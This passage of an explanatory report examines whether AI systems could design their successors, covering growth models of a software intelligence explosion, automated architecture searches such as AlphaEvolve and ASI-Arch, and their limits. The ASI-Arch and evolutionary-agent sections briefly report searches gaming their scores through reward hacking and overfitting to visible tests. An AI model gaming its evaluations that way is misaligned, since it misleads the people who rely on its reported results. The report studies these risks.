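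Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Discovered, Not Designed*, when their team at Meta had a language model search for better ways to train a small coding model. The best design it found raised the score by 6.64% on the larger model used to choose between designs. On 632 fresh coding problems, that advantage disappeared. The best candidates from the team's two search methods solved 23.10% and 22.94%, against an average of 23.26% for the unmodified training method. These small differences may be noise. Designs for recommending videos, however, did carry over to new data.

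The Human Genome Project could be divided into independent pieces. Two laboratories could sequence two stretches of DNA without talking to each other, and the stretches would still fit together because they came from the same chromosome. Two good algorithmic ideas may not combine. Karpathy's 20 improvements did, at least on a small model, but SkyPilot, a company that makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, found that the order and grouping of tests mattered. It gave an agent 16 GPUs and let it run about 910 autoresearch experiments in eight hours. An agent with a single GPU tries one change at a time, but this one could test 10 to 13 variants at once, and it noticed interactions between settings that one-at-a-time testing would miss.

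Another difficulty for the volunteers' project is that each new record changes everyone's starting point, so a result from an hour ago may no longer apply. SETI@home did not have this problem, because one computer's recording did not change when another computer finished analyzing its own.

Peng and colleagues partly avoided this problem by dividing the search by data and looking for complete designs in each part. They ran five searches in parallel, each training a 185-million-parameter language model on 2% or 5% of the full training text. A promising change had to work on at least two of the other four subsets, then in two medium-sized trials, before it was tested with full training. With the same total compute, each of the five searches completed 100 rounds, compared with 14 for searches that used full training every time. The divided search produced 13 designs that met the team's standard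 for success, while searching with full training produced none. The best accuracy gain was 2.48% with the divided search and 0.92% with full training.

This is good evidence that a search can be broken into parts that each need less compute. But the full-size model in the test was very small, and a complete run took thousands of GPU-hours. The test doesn't show that the same screening would pick the right designs for a model a thousand times larger.

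At SkyPilot, an experiment took an average of about eight and a half minutes of one GPU's time. Karpathy thinks a swarm of agents can improve any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a less compute-intensive stand-in, such as training a smaller network. His claim depends largely on that condition. A DNA centre could check a doubtful stretch by reading it again and comparing the two readings. For an architecture, the equivalent is to train the large model, the compute-intensive test that everyone is trying to avoid.

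Even checks that take little compute can mislead. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of identical code give slightly different scores, and a small gain may be only this random variation. As adlrocha points out, hundreds of experiments scored on the same test data can also fit the quirks of that data. The genome project's error limit of one in 10,000 was useful because it applied to the DNA sequence itself, which was what people wanted.

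The Human Genome Project's leaders announced in 2003 that large-scale sequencing had reached its "natural conclusion", although they had covered only about 92% of the genome. Another group finished the rest in 2022. Still, researchers could count the letters that remained, whereas nobody knows how many useful algorithmic ideas are left to find. A lab can set a goal for its own search, such as halving the cost of training a certain model, but reaching that goal wouldn't show how much further the search could go.

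Sharing is the feature that transfers best, though it does not always help. The agents in Peng and colleagues' searches shared both successes and failures through a common ledger. In the search for better ranking systems, this raised the average of the best gains on five datasets from 7.01% to 8.97%. On two of the five, the searches that shared nothing did better, in one case gaining 11.52% against 3.88%. In its language-model search, the team also hid the full-training results from the agents, because it feared that a few early successes would push every search towards similar designs. Early release carried no such risk in the genome project, because seeing another centre's sequence could not lead anyone to sequence the wrong letters.

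### What the precedents can and cannot tell

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) offers a better test of whether a huge injection of money can speed up a technology than resemblance to any single project. The test is how readily the problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once, which Levin and Maas call its "surface area". They argue that even if the US government had spent 40% of national income on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, and more money could speed up work on each.

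The signs they suggest looking for include a clear list of sub-problems, several approaches that can run in parallel, and fast feedback. Machine search over small models has the last two, but it has no list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to a much better AI system. Clune's list of building blocks comes closest, but he called it very partial and expected that combining the blocks would be very difficult.

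Levin and Maas also treat funding as a clue to feasibility, since investors with inside knowledge tend to fund what looks achievable. In 2020 they noted that no AI lab had secured a multibillion-dollar annual budget. Funding looks different now that a company as new as Discovery Loop can raise $1.2 billion. But funders can be wrong, even collectively. The US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on a programme aimed at what people would now call general AI, and Levin and Maas say the agency misjudged how ready the science was.

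That failure matters because people usually choose successes as precedents. Levin and Maas, for example, note that the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the genome project and two big physics projects all succeeded through large-scale engineering, and see no compelling reason to expect general AI to be different. But those projects are on the list partly because they worked. A list of every ambitious programme, including DARPA's, would show a lower success rate. The genome project's critics were wrong about genomes, but that is no evidence that critics of machine-designed AI are wrong too.

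The Human Genome Project also began in 1990 with much less doubt about whether its goal could be reached. Human DNA certainly had a sequence, and researchers already had a chemical method for reading it, although the method was too slow. There may or may not be a design for a much better AI system that people could find by searching within a realistic budget. The genome project's good organization is not evidence either way.

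The Human Genome Project has practical lessons for a lab that has decided to try using machines to design its next AI systems. Green and colleagues stress investing in tools from the start, setting explicit milestones and quality measures, and planning early for how the pieces will fit together. For a lab with hundreds of machine-found improvements, planning early would mean reserving compute to test them in combination before using it all to find more.

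The genome project is also a precedent for automating only part of the research cycle. Its machines ran a known procedure faster, while people designed the machines and decided what to sequence. Choosing which letters to read took little research taste, since the goal was to read all of them. This precedent fits Discovery Loop's complaint that researchers run too many experiments by hand, but it gives much less support to the claim that machines can take over the inventing, because people still did that.

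## Growth models of what happens when machines supply the ideas

If machines took over the inventing, progress would probably jump at first, because a lab could run far more artificial researchers than it could hire human ones. Progress might then keep accelerating or gradually slow down. Economists study this by specifying how fast a technology improves for a given amount of research, then assuming the technology does the research itself.

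Eth and Davidson (2025) apply this approach to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought. They assume that AI can do every research task and that the number of chips stays fixed, so only software can improve. They define software as everything except the chips, including architectures, training methods, data and the tools around a model.

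### When progress speeds up

Eth and Davidson describe their model mostly in words, but it belongs to a family that economists write like this:

dS/dt = k × E^λ × S^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which software improves. On the right side:

- S is software quality, measured so that doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much research.
- E is research effort.
- λ (lambda) measures how well parallel effort adds up. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work.
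- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, doubling software quality makes the remaining ideas harder to find, so the same research effort produces only about 71% of the earlier growth rate. But if machines do the research, the same chips supply twice the effort, which multiplies the growth rate by about 1.52. The two effects together bring growth to about 1.07 times its earlier rate, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time.

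If the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take about 7.5 years and the next ten about 3.7. Infinitely many doublings would occur within about 15 years of the start. No real technology can improve infinitely, so the equation must stop applying at some point.

With λ = 0.35 instead, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, and the first ten take almost 17 years. Growth accelerates only when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. In the first example r is 1.2, and in this one it is 0.7.

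Eth and Davidson illustrate the same threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled efficiency, so the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress is slowing down.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it is. Eth and Davidson also work through a case with r = 0.7, in which each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. This figure is higher than 11% because they ignore duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ at 1. Although progress is slowing in this case, software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year if the first doubling takes only a month.

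### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before machines supply the ideas by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For example, if software quality doubled every 9 months and research effort doubled every 12 months, r would be about 1.3.

Most of Eth and Davidson's data come from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's central estimates of r are 1.4 for computer vision (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The last two are standard computer science problems that usually involve no neural networks, so they are weaker evidence about AI.

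Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate to a best guess of roughly 1 to 4, because these figures leave out improvements made after the main training run and gains in what models can do. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers got more compute each year, while their model holds hardware fixed.

The final range extends well above and below 1, and its position depends heavily on adjustments that are educated guesses. The vision data also measure the cost of training a system, whereas the number of artificial researchers depends on the cost of running one. Eth and Davidson think the two costs fall at similar rates. They conclude that accelerating progress is "at least decently likely" if machines automate all the research, but that nobody can be confident either way.

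A later analysis by Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that, after full automation, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clune and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary, and the absence of any other bottleneck is a very large assumption.

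### What if experiments are the scarce input?

The basic equation treats research effort as one quantity, but effort combines labour, meaning thinking done by people or machines, with compute for experiments. The distinction matters because automation might increase labour enormously without adding compute. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers, so a thousandfold increase is a reasonable case to test.

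The result depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute and a lab responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If the lab barely changes that ratio, σ is close to zero, which suggests that each researcher needs a certain amount of compute to be useful.

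A standard formula for combining the two inputs with equal weights is:

E = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is labour and C is compute. Both start at 1, then labour rises to 1,000 while compute stays at 1. The last column uses λ = 0.6 to convert research effort into the speed of progress.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort | Most that labour alone can ever give | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
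| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 3.8 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit | 8 |
| 2.58 | 330 | No limit | 32 |

At an elasticity of 2/3, the thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort less than fourfold, and a millionfold increase would add almost nothing more. Human designers might be the bottleneck in such a lab before automation, but compute would quickly become the bottleneck afterwards. The fourfold ceiling also depends on the weights, and would be sixteenfold if compute's weight were a quarter instead of a half.

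*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how this changes the condition on r. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2, which has the same effect as Eth and Davidson's decision to halve their estimate. If σ is below 1, progress on fixed hardware can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

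They also tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the labs used much more of it per researcher. Taken at face value, the data give an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean labour can replace compute quite easily.

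Results from small models don't always carry over to large ones, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments (those close in size to the largest models) instead of raw compute. Each of these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers because the largest models grew so fast. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

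Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments a lab can run constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, in a check that changed how they calculated compute prices, although they describe their checks as giving similar results.

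Compute multipliers could ease the compute limit. If each software doubling also halved the compute needed for a useful experiment, both inputs would double together and the original condition, r above 1, would apply again. Eth and Davidson add that artificial researchers could catch bugs before a run, stop runs once the answer is clear, and extrapolate from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But if labs use all the saved compute for larger models, the number of frontier-sized experiments doesn't rise.

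### The 2026 attempt to measure the whole loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on labour and compute inconclusive. They try to avoid the problem by estimating how strongly better AI raises research productivity overall. They express this as an elasticity in the ordinary sense, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a feedback loop gives the loop's total strength.

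Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. That increases research productivity by nearly half if each point raises it by 9%, and almost doubles it if each point raises it by 15%. They assume that r is about 1, which means productivity has to double each time to keep the next improvement on schedule. From AI engineers' reports of their own speed-ups, they estimate that each point currently raises productivity by about 9%. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to accelerate by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

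The conclusion is very sensitive to r. If r is 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, a productivity gain of only 44% per doubling would be enough to reach the threshold, and the estimated loop would already be just past it. But r may be below 1 if research effort is now growing faster than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

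### Gain, hardness and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, takes a different route to a similar threshold. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number, familiar from epidemics, and asks whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or smaller improvement in the next development cycle. The number is:

reproduction number = gain × closure ÷ hardness

Gain is how much a better AI could raise research productivity. Closure is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system. Hardness is how quickly further progress becomes difficult. When the reproduction number is above 1, improvements amplify from cycle to cycle. If closure is perfect and S measures capability, then gain is λ, hardness is β, and the reproduction number is r.

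Closure here is distinct from the degree of automation. A lab whose staff efficiently check and adopt AI-generated ideas can have high closure, while a fully automated lab can have low closure if most of its ideas fail in testing.

Burtsev also includes a delay of half a year before an improvement leads to better research. The delay limits the speed of growth but doesn't change the threshold. With a reproduction number of 1.5, an improvement can grow by at most 50% per half-year cycle, however much effort the lab adds.

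In the basic equation, r stays constant forever. Burtsev lets hardness rise as AI approaches the limits of its current paradigm, so a period of amplification eventually ends. He simulates several levels of gain and marks two points on his capability scale, for human-level AI and superintelligence:

| Scenario | Gain | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
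| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The "smooth scaling" case never crosses the threshold, but feedback brings superintelligence about 22 years earlier. In the "weak amplification" case, the reproduction number rises only slightly above 1 and falls back well before human-level AI. A lab could easily mistake this amplification for ordinary progress.

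Burtsev emphasizes that these are not forecasts. He set the 24-year baseline from surveys of experts, placed the two points for illustration, and chose the gains to produce different kinds of behaviour. No data yet show which row is closest to reality.

His model also covers several labs that learn from one another. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and each gains 0.4 from the other's work. Neither can sustain amplification by itself, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Someone measuring only one lab could therefore miss acceleration across the industry.

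### Seven kinds of friction

*From AGI to ASI* lists seven things that could slow the move from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with what might offset each one. It has no growth equation of its own, but most of the seven correspond to something in the growth models.

| Friction | What might offset it | Where it would enter a growth model |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs short | AI-generated data and simulations | A missing input |
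| Money, energy or chips run short | Income from AI and greater efficiency | Less compute |
| Neural networks reach their limits | New paradigms, perhaps found with AI's help | A ceiling on S |
| Research gets harder | Better and cheaper artificial researchers | A high β |
| AI cannot form new concepts | Large groups of AI systems, or learning from the physical world | Some ideas stay out of reach |
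| Tests of progress fall behind | Tests made by AI, or open-ended goals | Effort spent on false improvements |
| People slow it down deliberately | Competition between companies and countries | Outside the equation |

The paper answers the objection that research gets harder with a calculation. Keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, but at current rates of growth in chips and software efficiency, a lab could multiply its artificial researchers by 18 in little more than a year. The paper therefore considers the growing difficulty "perhaps only" a minor friction. It acknowledges, however, that the calculation covers only the thinking and that experiments still take time and compute.

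The doubt about new concepts is most relevant to whether machines can supply ideas. One question in the paper is what a modern model would discover if it were trained only on science from before Newton. Such a model seems highly unlikely to reach general relativity without concepts like calculus or universal gravitation. AI has since produced major new mathematics, including a proof about the fluid-flow equations that the paper mentions, so it can go beyond known results. These results don't show whether AI can invent the concepts behind a new field, but designing a better AI system may not require new concepts.

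### Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but does not expect an explosion. He says recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop, gains that increase from one round to the next, and no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to break all three assumptions. He argues that adding more agents and compute to a problem produces more repetition and waste.

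Lambert's most specific argument is that the research that machines can automate is too narrow. An agent can reduce a model's error on one test, but a model that scores better is not always more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also draws on Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance makes the next one harder.

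The equations already include much of this, since repetition among agents lowers λ and the complexity brake is a high β. Lambert estimates neither, so he shows that losses exist but not that they are large enough to keep r below 1.

Acceleration is also possible in a loop with losses. In Burtsev's "transient takeoff" scenario, half the potential gain is lost at the start, but the reproduction number is still 1.5. Lambert's third assumption is therefore stricter than necessary.

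Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential". If he means that S grows by a fixed amount each year, r would have to be 0.5 or lower, which is the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range. But many capability scores rise by a fixed number of points each time the underlying efficiency doubles. If such a score rises in a straight line over time, S is growing exponentially, so Lambert and his opponents could both cite the same chart as evidence.

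His point about narrowness is harder to answer, because the basic models use a single number for software quality. Cunningham and colleagues examine what happens when AI improves only one part of it. Suppose a training process has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls by only about half. Further work on that stage saves almost nothing, so the acceleration ends as a "growth spurt" unless AI also learns to improve the other stage. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new architectures.

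Chan and colleagues have only indirect evidence on tasks that resist automation. They cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes such tasks, but say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the problem by separating improvements that let the same chips do more AI research from those that shrink the share of tasks only people can do. In its model, tasks are complements, so extra work on some can't fully make up for missing work on others. The model omits limits on compute for experiments, however, so a favourable result would not answer the compute objection.

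### What the models assume

Growth models can show that a conclusion such as Good's doesn't follow. A lab could automate all its research and still see progress slow if r were below 1 or experiments became the bottleneck. The models also make disagreements more precise, since someone who expects an explosion and someone who doesn't may just be assuming different values of β or σ.

The models are not evidence that machines can have good ideas or recognize them, because most of the models assume it. They also can't establish that past values of r will hold after machines take over the research. Those values come from decades in which human researchers had more compute almost every year, and none of the data come from a lab with a thousand times more labour and the same chips.

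Better data could still narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would help nearly as much as doubling both, people are the bottleneck in that lab. But the answers would be opinions, and only about a doubling, whereas the argument for machine designers depends on increases of a thousandfold or more.

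## Experiments in which machines invent and test algorithms

Since about 2016, researchers have tested directly whether machines can produce useful algorithmic ideas, by having programs propose designs, run them and keep the ones that score best. Researchers have gradually handed more of the design work to the programs, but people have still decided how to score the designs.

### Searching a menu, and searching without one

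In neural architecture search, a program designs a neural network by choosing from options that people listed beforehand. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) had a small network, the controller, choose the settings of an image classifier one layer at a time. It chose the height and width of each layer's filters (small windows that scan the image for patterns) from 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 or 64. It also chose which earlier layers to connect to each layer. The software then trained the resulting network, measured its accuracy on images held back from training, and adjusted the controller so that it would more often make the choices that produced accurate networks.

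One automated search chose each layer of a neural network from 64 options, which gives about 10^27 possible 15-layer networks before counting the different ways to connect the layers. After training 12,800 networks, the search found one that misclassified 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. That was 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best network of a similar kind, though another hand-designed network in the same comparison had an error rate of 3.46%.

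The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that an early architecture search used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks, or roughly 400,000 to 540,000 GPU-hours. Later methods needed far less computing time.

People had chosen the type of layer and the training procedure, and they had filled the menu with options already known to work. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *AutoML-Zero* that such menus contain so many good designs that advanced search methods often do only slightly better than picking at random. Much of the credit for the results therefore belongs to the people who chose the options.

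Real and colleagues tried to do without one, using a search that built whole learning programs out of 65 mathematical operations of the kind people learn by the end of high school. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction, and learned from the error. The search kept a population of programs. At each step it took a random handful, copied the best of them with a random change, and removed the oldest program in the population to make room. Quoc Le, who later co-founded Discovery Loop, worked on both projects.

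Starting from nothing, the search rediscovered a two-layer neural network and backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change each weight. The researchers made this easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs and fixing the length of each part to match the known solution. They then lifted these restrictions and searched for programs that could sort tiny images into two classes. The best program classified 84.06% of the images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network. It used several techniques that human researchers had also found useful, such as adding noise to the input.

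So much freedom makes good programs very rare. Even on the easiest kind of task, and with the restrictions in place, only about one random program in 10 million matched a simple hand-designed solution. The search needed a lot of computation to reach a fairly old idea. Its programs also handled one example at a time and had no loops, so they could not express some techniques that the best networks of 2020 relied on.

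### The loop that language models made possible

Language models offer a way around this problem, because the changes they suggest are much more likely to work than random edits. Since 2025, most experiments have used roughly the same loop:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes new versions.
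3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The system stores the programs and scores, and uses the best ones as the starting point for the next round.

The best-known example is the system described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It uses a fast Gemini model to try many ideas and a stronger one to suggest better ones. Google has put several of the resulting programs to work:

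- A rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide compute.
- A better way of splitting up large matrix multiplications made one of Gemini's kernels (the low-level routines that run on the chips) 23% faster, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- A rewrite removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in a coming generation of its AI chips.

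The system also sped up a widely used attention kernel by up to 32.5%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. Google first sold access to selected customers, then opened it to customers generally from July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria 2025, updated announcement). The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, although a customer's code probably has more room for improvement than Gemini's.

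These gains are good evidence that human effort was a bottleneck for this kind of work, since the system took only days to find improvements that engineers had not found. But the effect on AI progress is much smaller. If a 23% faster kernel cut total training time by 1%, that kernel originally took up roughly 5% of training time. A 1% saving is a compute multiplier of about 1.01, so it would take around 70 such savings to halve training time.

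Each of these improvements makes an existing computation run faster or use fewer resources, without changing what Gemini learns. A program can check such gains quickly.

Other groups have built their own versions of the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source implementation, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Some systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, use the loop to modify their own code.

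### What the loop actually changes

A score can rise because a system finds a new idea, adjusts numbers in an old one, or exploits quirks of the evaluator. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by recording 121 runs of four such agents on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. They had a language model label every edit by type, and its labels exactly matched a person's on 74.5% of 200 sampled edits.

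The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure were rarer, but each was more likely to raise the score. The searches also wasted a lot of effort. About 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted, and most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program.

Some of the gains came from overfitting. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programming solutions on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system gained 1,606.

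The study covers short runs of 100 rounds, and none of its tasks involved designing an AI system, so the proportions may differ in an AI lab. But the result is a reason to check what a search changed as well as how it scored. A search that mostly adjusts numbers can save people a lot of tedious work without supplying many of the ideas they are supposedly short of.

People also do more in this loop than the word "automated" suggests. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what to ask for only after seeing what the system produced from their first attempt.

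In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Sankaralingam (2026), a researcher at NVIDIA, thinks that human intuition is becoming the limiting factor in chip design, since a company seriously explores only 50 to 100 structurally different designs per generation of chips. Yet he also argues that the scarce resource is "problem formulation", because good solutions follow once somebody has stated the problem precisely enough.

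His evidence is 165 runs in which a language model was given the problem from a published paper but not the solution. It reproduced the known solution in 32% of runs and found a valid alternative in 64%. The model may have recalled some of the reproduced solutions from its training data, since they were withheld only from its instructions. If he is right, human design capacity could remain the bottleneck even when machines supply every solution, because people would still choose the problems.

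### ASI-Arch, a search for new architectures

ASI-Arch comes closer than AlphaEvolve to designing a successor system, because it changes a language model's architecture and not just the speed of its code. Xu and colleagues applied it to linear attention. A standard transformer compares each new word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work. The difficulty is to lose as little useful information as possible in the summary. The search started from DeltaNet, a human design from 2024 that also served as the baseline.

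The system has four parts:

- The Researcher proposes a change and writes the code for it in a single step. It works from one of the ten best designs so far, with four other good designs for reference. Separate checks reject proposals that repeat earlier ones or contain obvious errors.
- The Engineer trains a small model with the new design and tests it. If the code crashes, a debugging agent gets the error message and tries to fix it. The Engineer stops any run that trains at less than half the baseline's speed.
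- The Analyser compares the result with those of closely related designs and writes down what seems to have helped or hurt.
- The shared memory stores every experiment, together with about 150 notes on techniques from roughly 100 human papers. After each experiment, the system looks up the three notes most relevant to the design's weaknesses.

Language models fill the first three roles. The main run used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so such a system could probably get better results now.

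Each design gets a fitness score with three equal parts:

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's score]

Loss is the error in predicting the next word. The function σ squeezes each improvement into a range from 0 to 1, so no single measurement can dominate. The judge is another language model, which rates the design's novelty, efficiency, complexity and elegance from 1 to 10. If a design gets 0.9 for loss, 0.9 for benchmarks and a rating of 7 from the judge, which converts to 0.67, its fitness is about 0.82.

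A third of the score therefore comes from a model's opinion, and that opinion matters more as the search goes on. After about 900 experiments, most of the leading designs were near the top of the σ scale, so further gains in loss barely raised their fitness. Xu and colleagues intended this so that the later search would favour more varied and principled designs. The judge's ratings rose throughout the run, but that is weak evidence of quality because the search selects for high ratings. Loss and benchmark scores also kept improving, which is more reassuring.

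The system discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because a gain that large usually means the model can see the words it is supposed to predict. This rule guards against one form of reward hacking, but it would also discard a real improvement of that size.

### From 1,773 experiments to one best design

Xu and colleagues tested designs at three sizes. (A token is a word or word fragment.)

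| Stage | Model size | Training text | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million weights | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| Verification | 340 million weights | 1 billion tokens | About 150 | 105 counted as best in class |
| Final test | 1.3 billion weights | 15 billion tokens | 5 | Best gained 0.97 points |

Exploration took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or between five and six per experiment, and the whole project took about 20,000. That total is tiny for a large lab and less than a twentieth of what Zoph and Le's search used, although the two projects ran on different chips and the later one started with better information.

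About 76% of the small designs passed the first test. Acceptable programs were millions of times rarer in AutoML-Zero's search. Language models evidently generate plausible architectures easily, at least when they can start from a good one and read notes on a hundred papers. Testing was the limit, and some 1,200 designs that had beaten the baseline were never tested at a larger size.

In the final test, the best machine design averaged 52.01% across 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human design. It gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34, but this compares the best of five machine designs with a single human one. On average, the five gained 0.56 points, about 1.6 times as much as Mamba2, and the weakest did worse than Mamba2.

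The gains were also smaller on new tests. The five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and 0.29 points on six others.

Differences of this size may not be stable. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.94 points above the original at 340 million weights and 0.58 points below it at 1.3 billion, on a somewhat different mix of tests. A lead of 0.97 points therefore needs confirming with more training runs and larger models.

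Speed is a bigger problem, because the purpose of linear attention is to save computation. The five machine designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used roughly 40% to 100% more memory. They also read prompts at a little over half DeltaNet's speed. In the time the fastest of them takes to train on a given amount of text, DeltaNet could train on about 20% more. A comparison with equal training time could therefore shrink or even reverse the gain. Engineers might recover some of the speed with better kernels, which ASI-Arch does not write.

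### Where the ideas came from

Each proposal could draw on the notes from human papers, on the system's own experiments, or on neither. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the parts of every design by source.

| Source of the idea | All 1,773 designs | The best 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original to the model | 10.1% | 6.6% |

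The labels are rough because it is often hard to say where an idea came from, but the original ideas did somewhat worse than the others, and learning from its own experiments seems to have helped the system. The best designs mostly combined familiar parts, such as gates that control how much information flows along each route. More exotic ideas, including some borrowed from physics, were rarely among them.

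Most human papers also combine known parts, and Clune thought people would find combining the parts hardest. Still, the run is better evidence that machines can combine known parts than that they can invent new ones. If a lab stopped publishing new human ideas, such a system might eventually have less to combine.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether people have to prepare the notes. They had GPT-5.5 find the papers and summarize them, then compared 120 results from each version. The best score was 2.55 out of 3 with the machine's notes and 2.52 with the human ones. Two runs with the same human notes ended 0.085 apart, so the 0.03 difference between the versions means very little. The system apparently does not need people to compile its reading list, but it still needs the papers.

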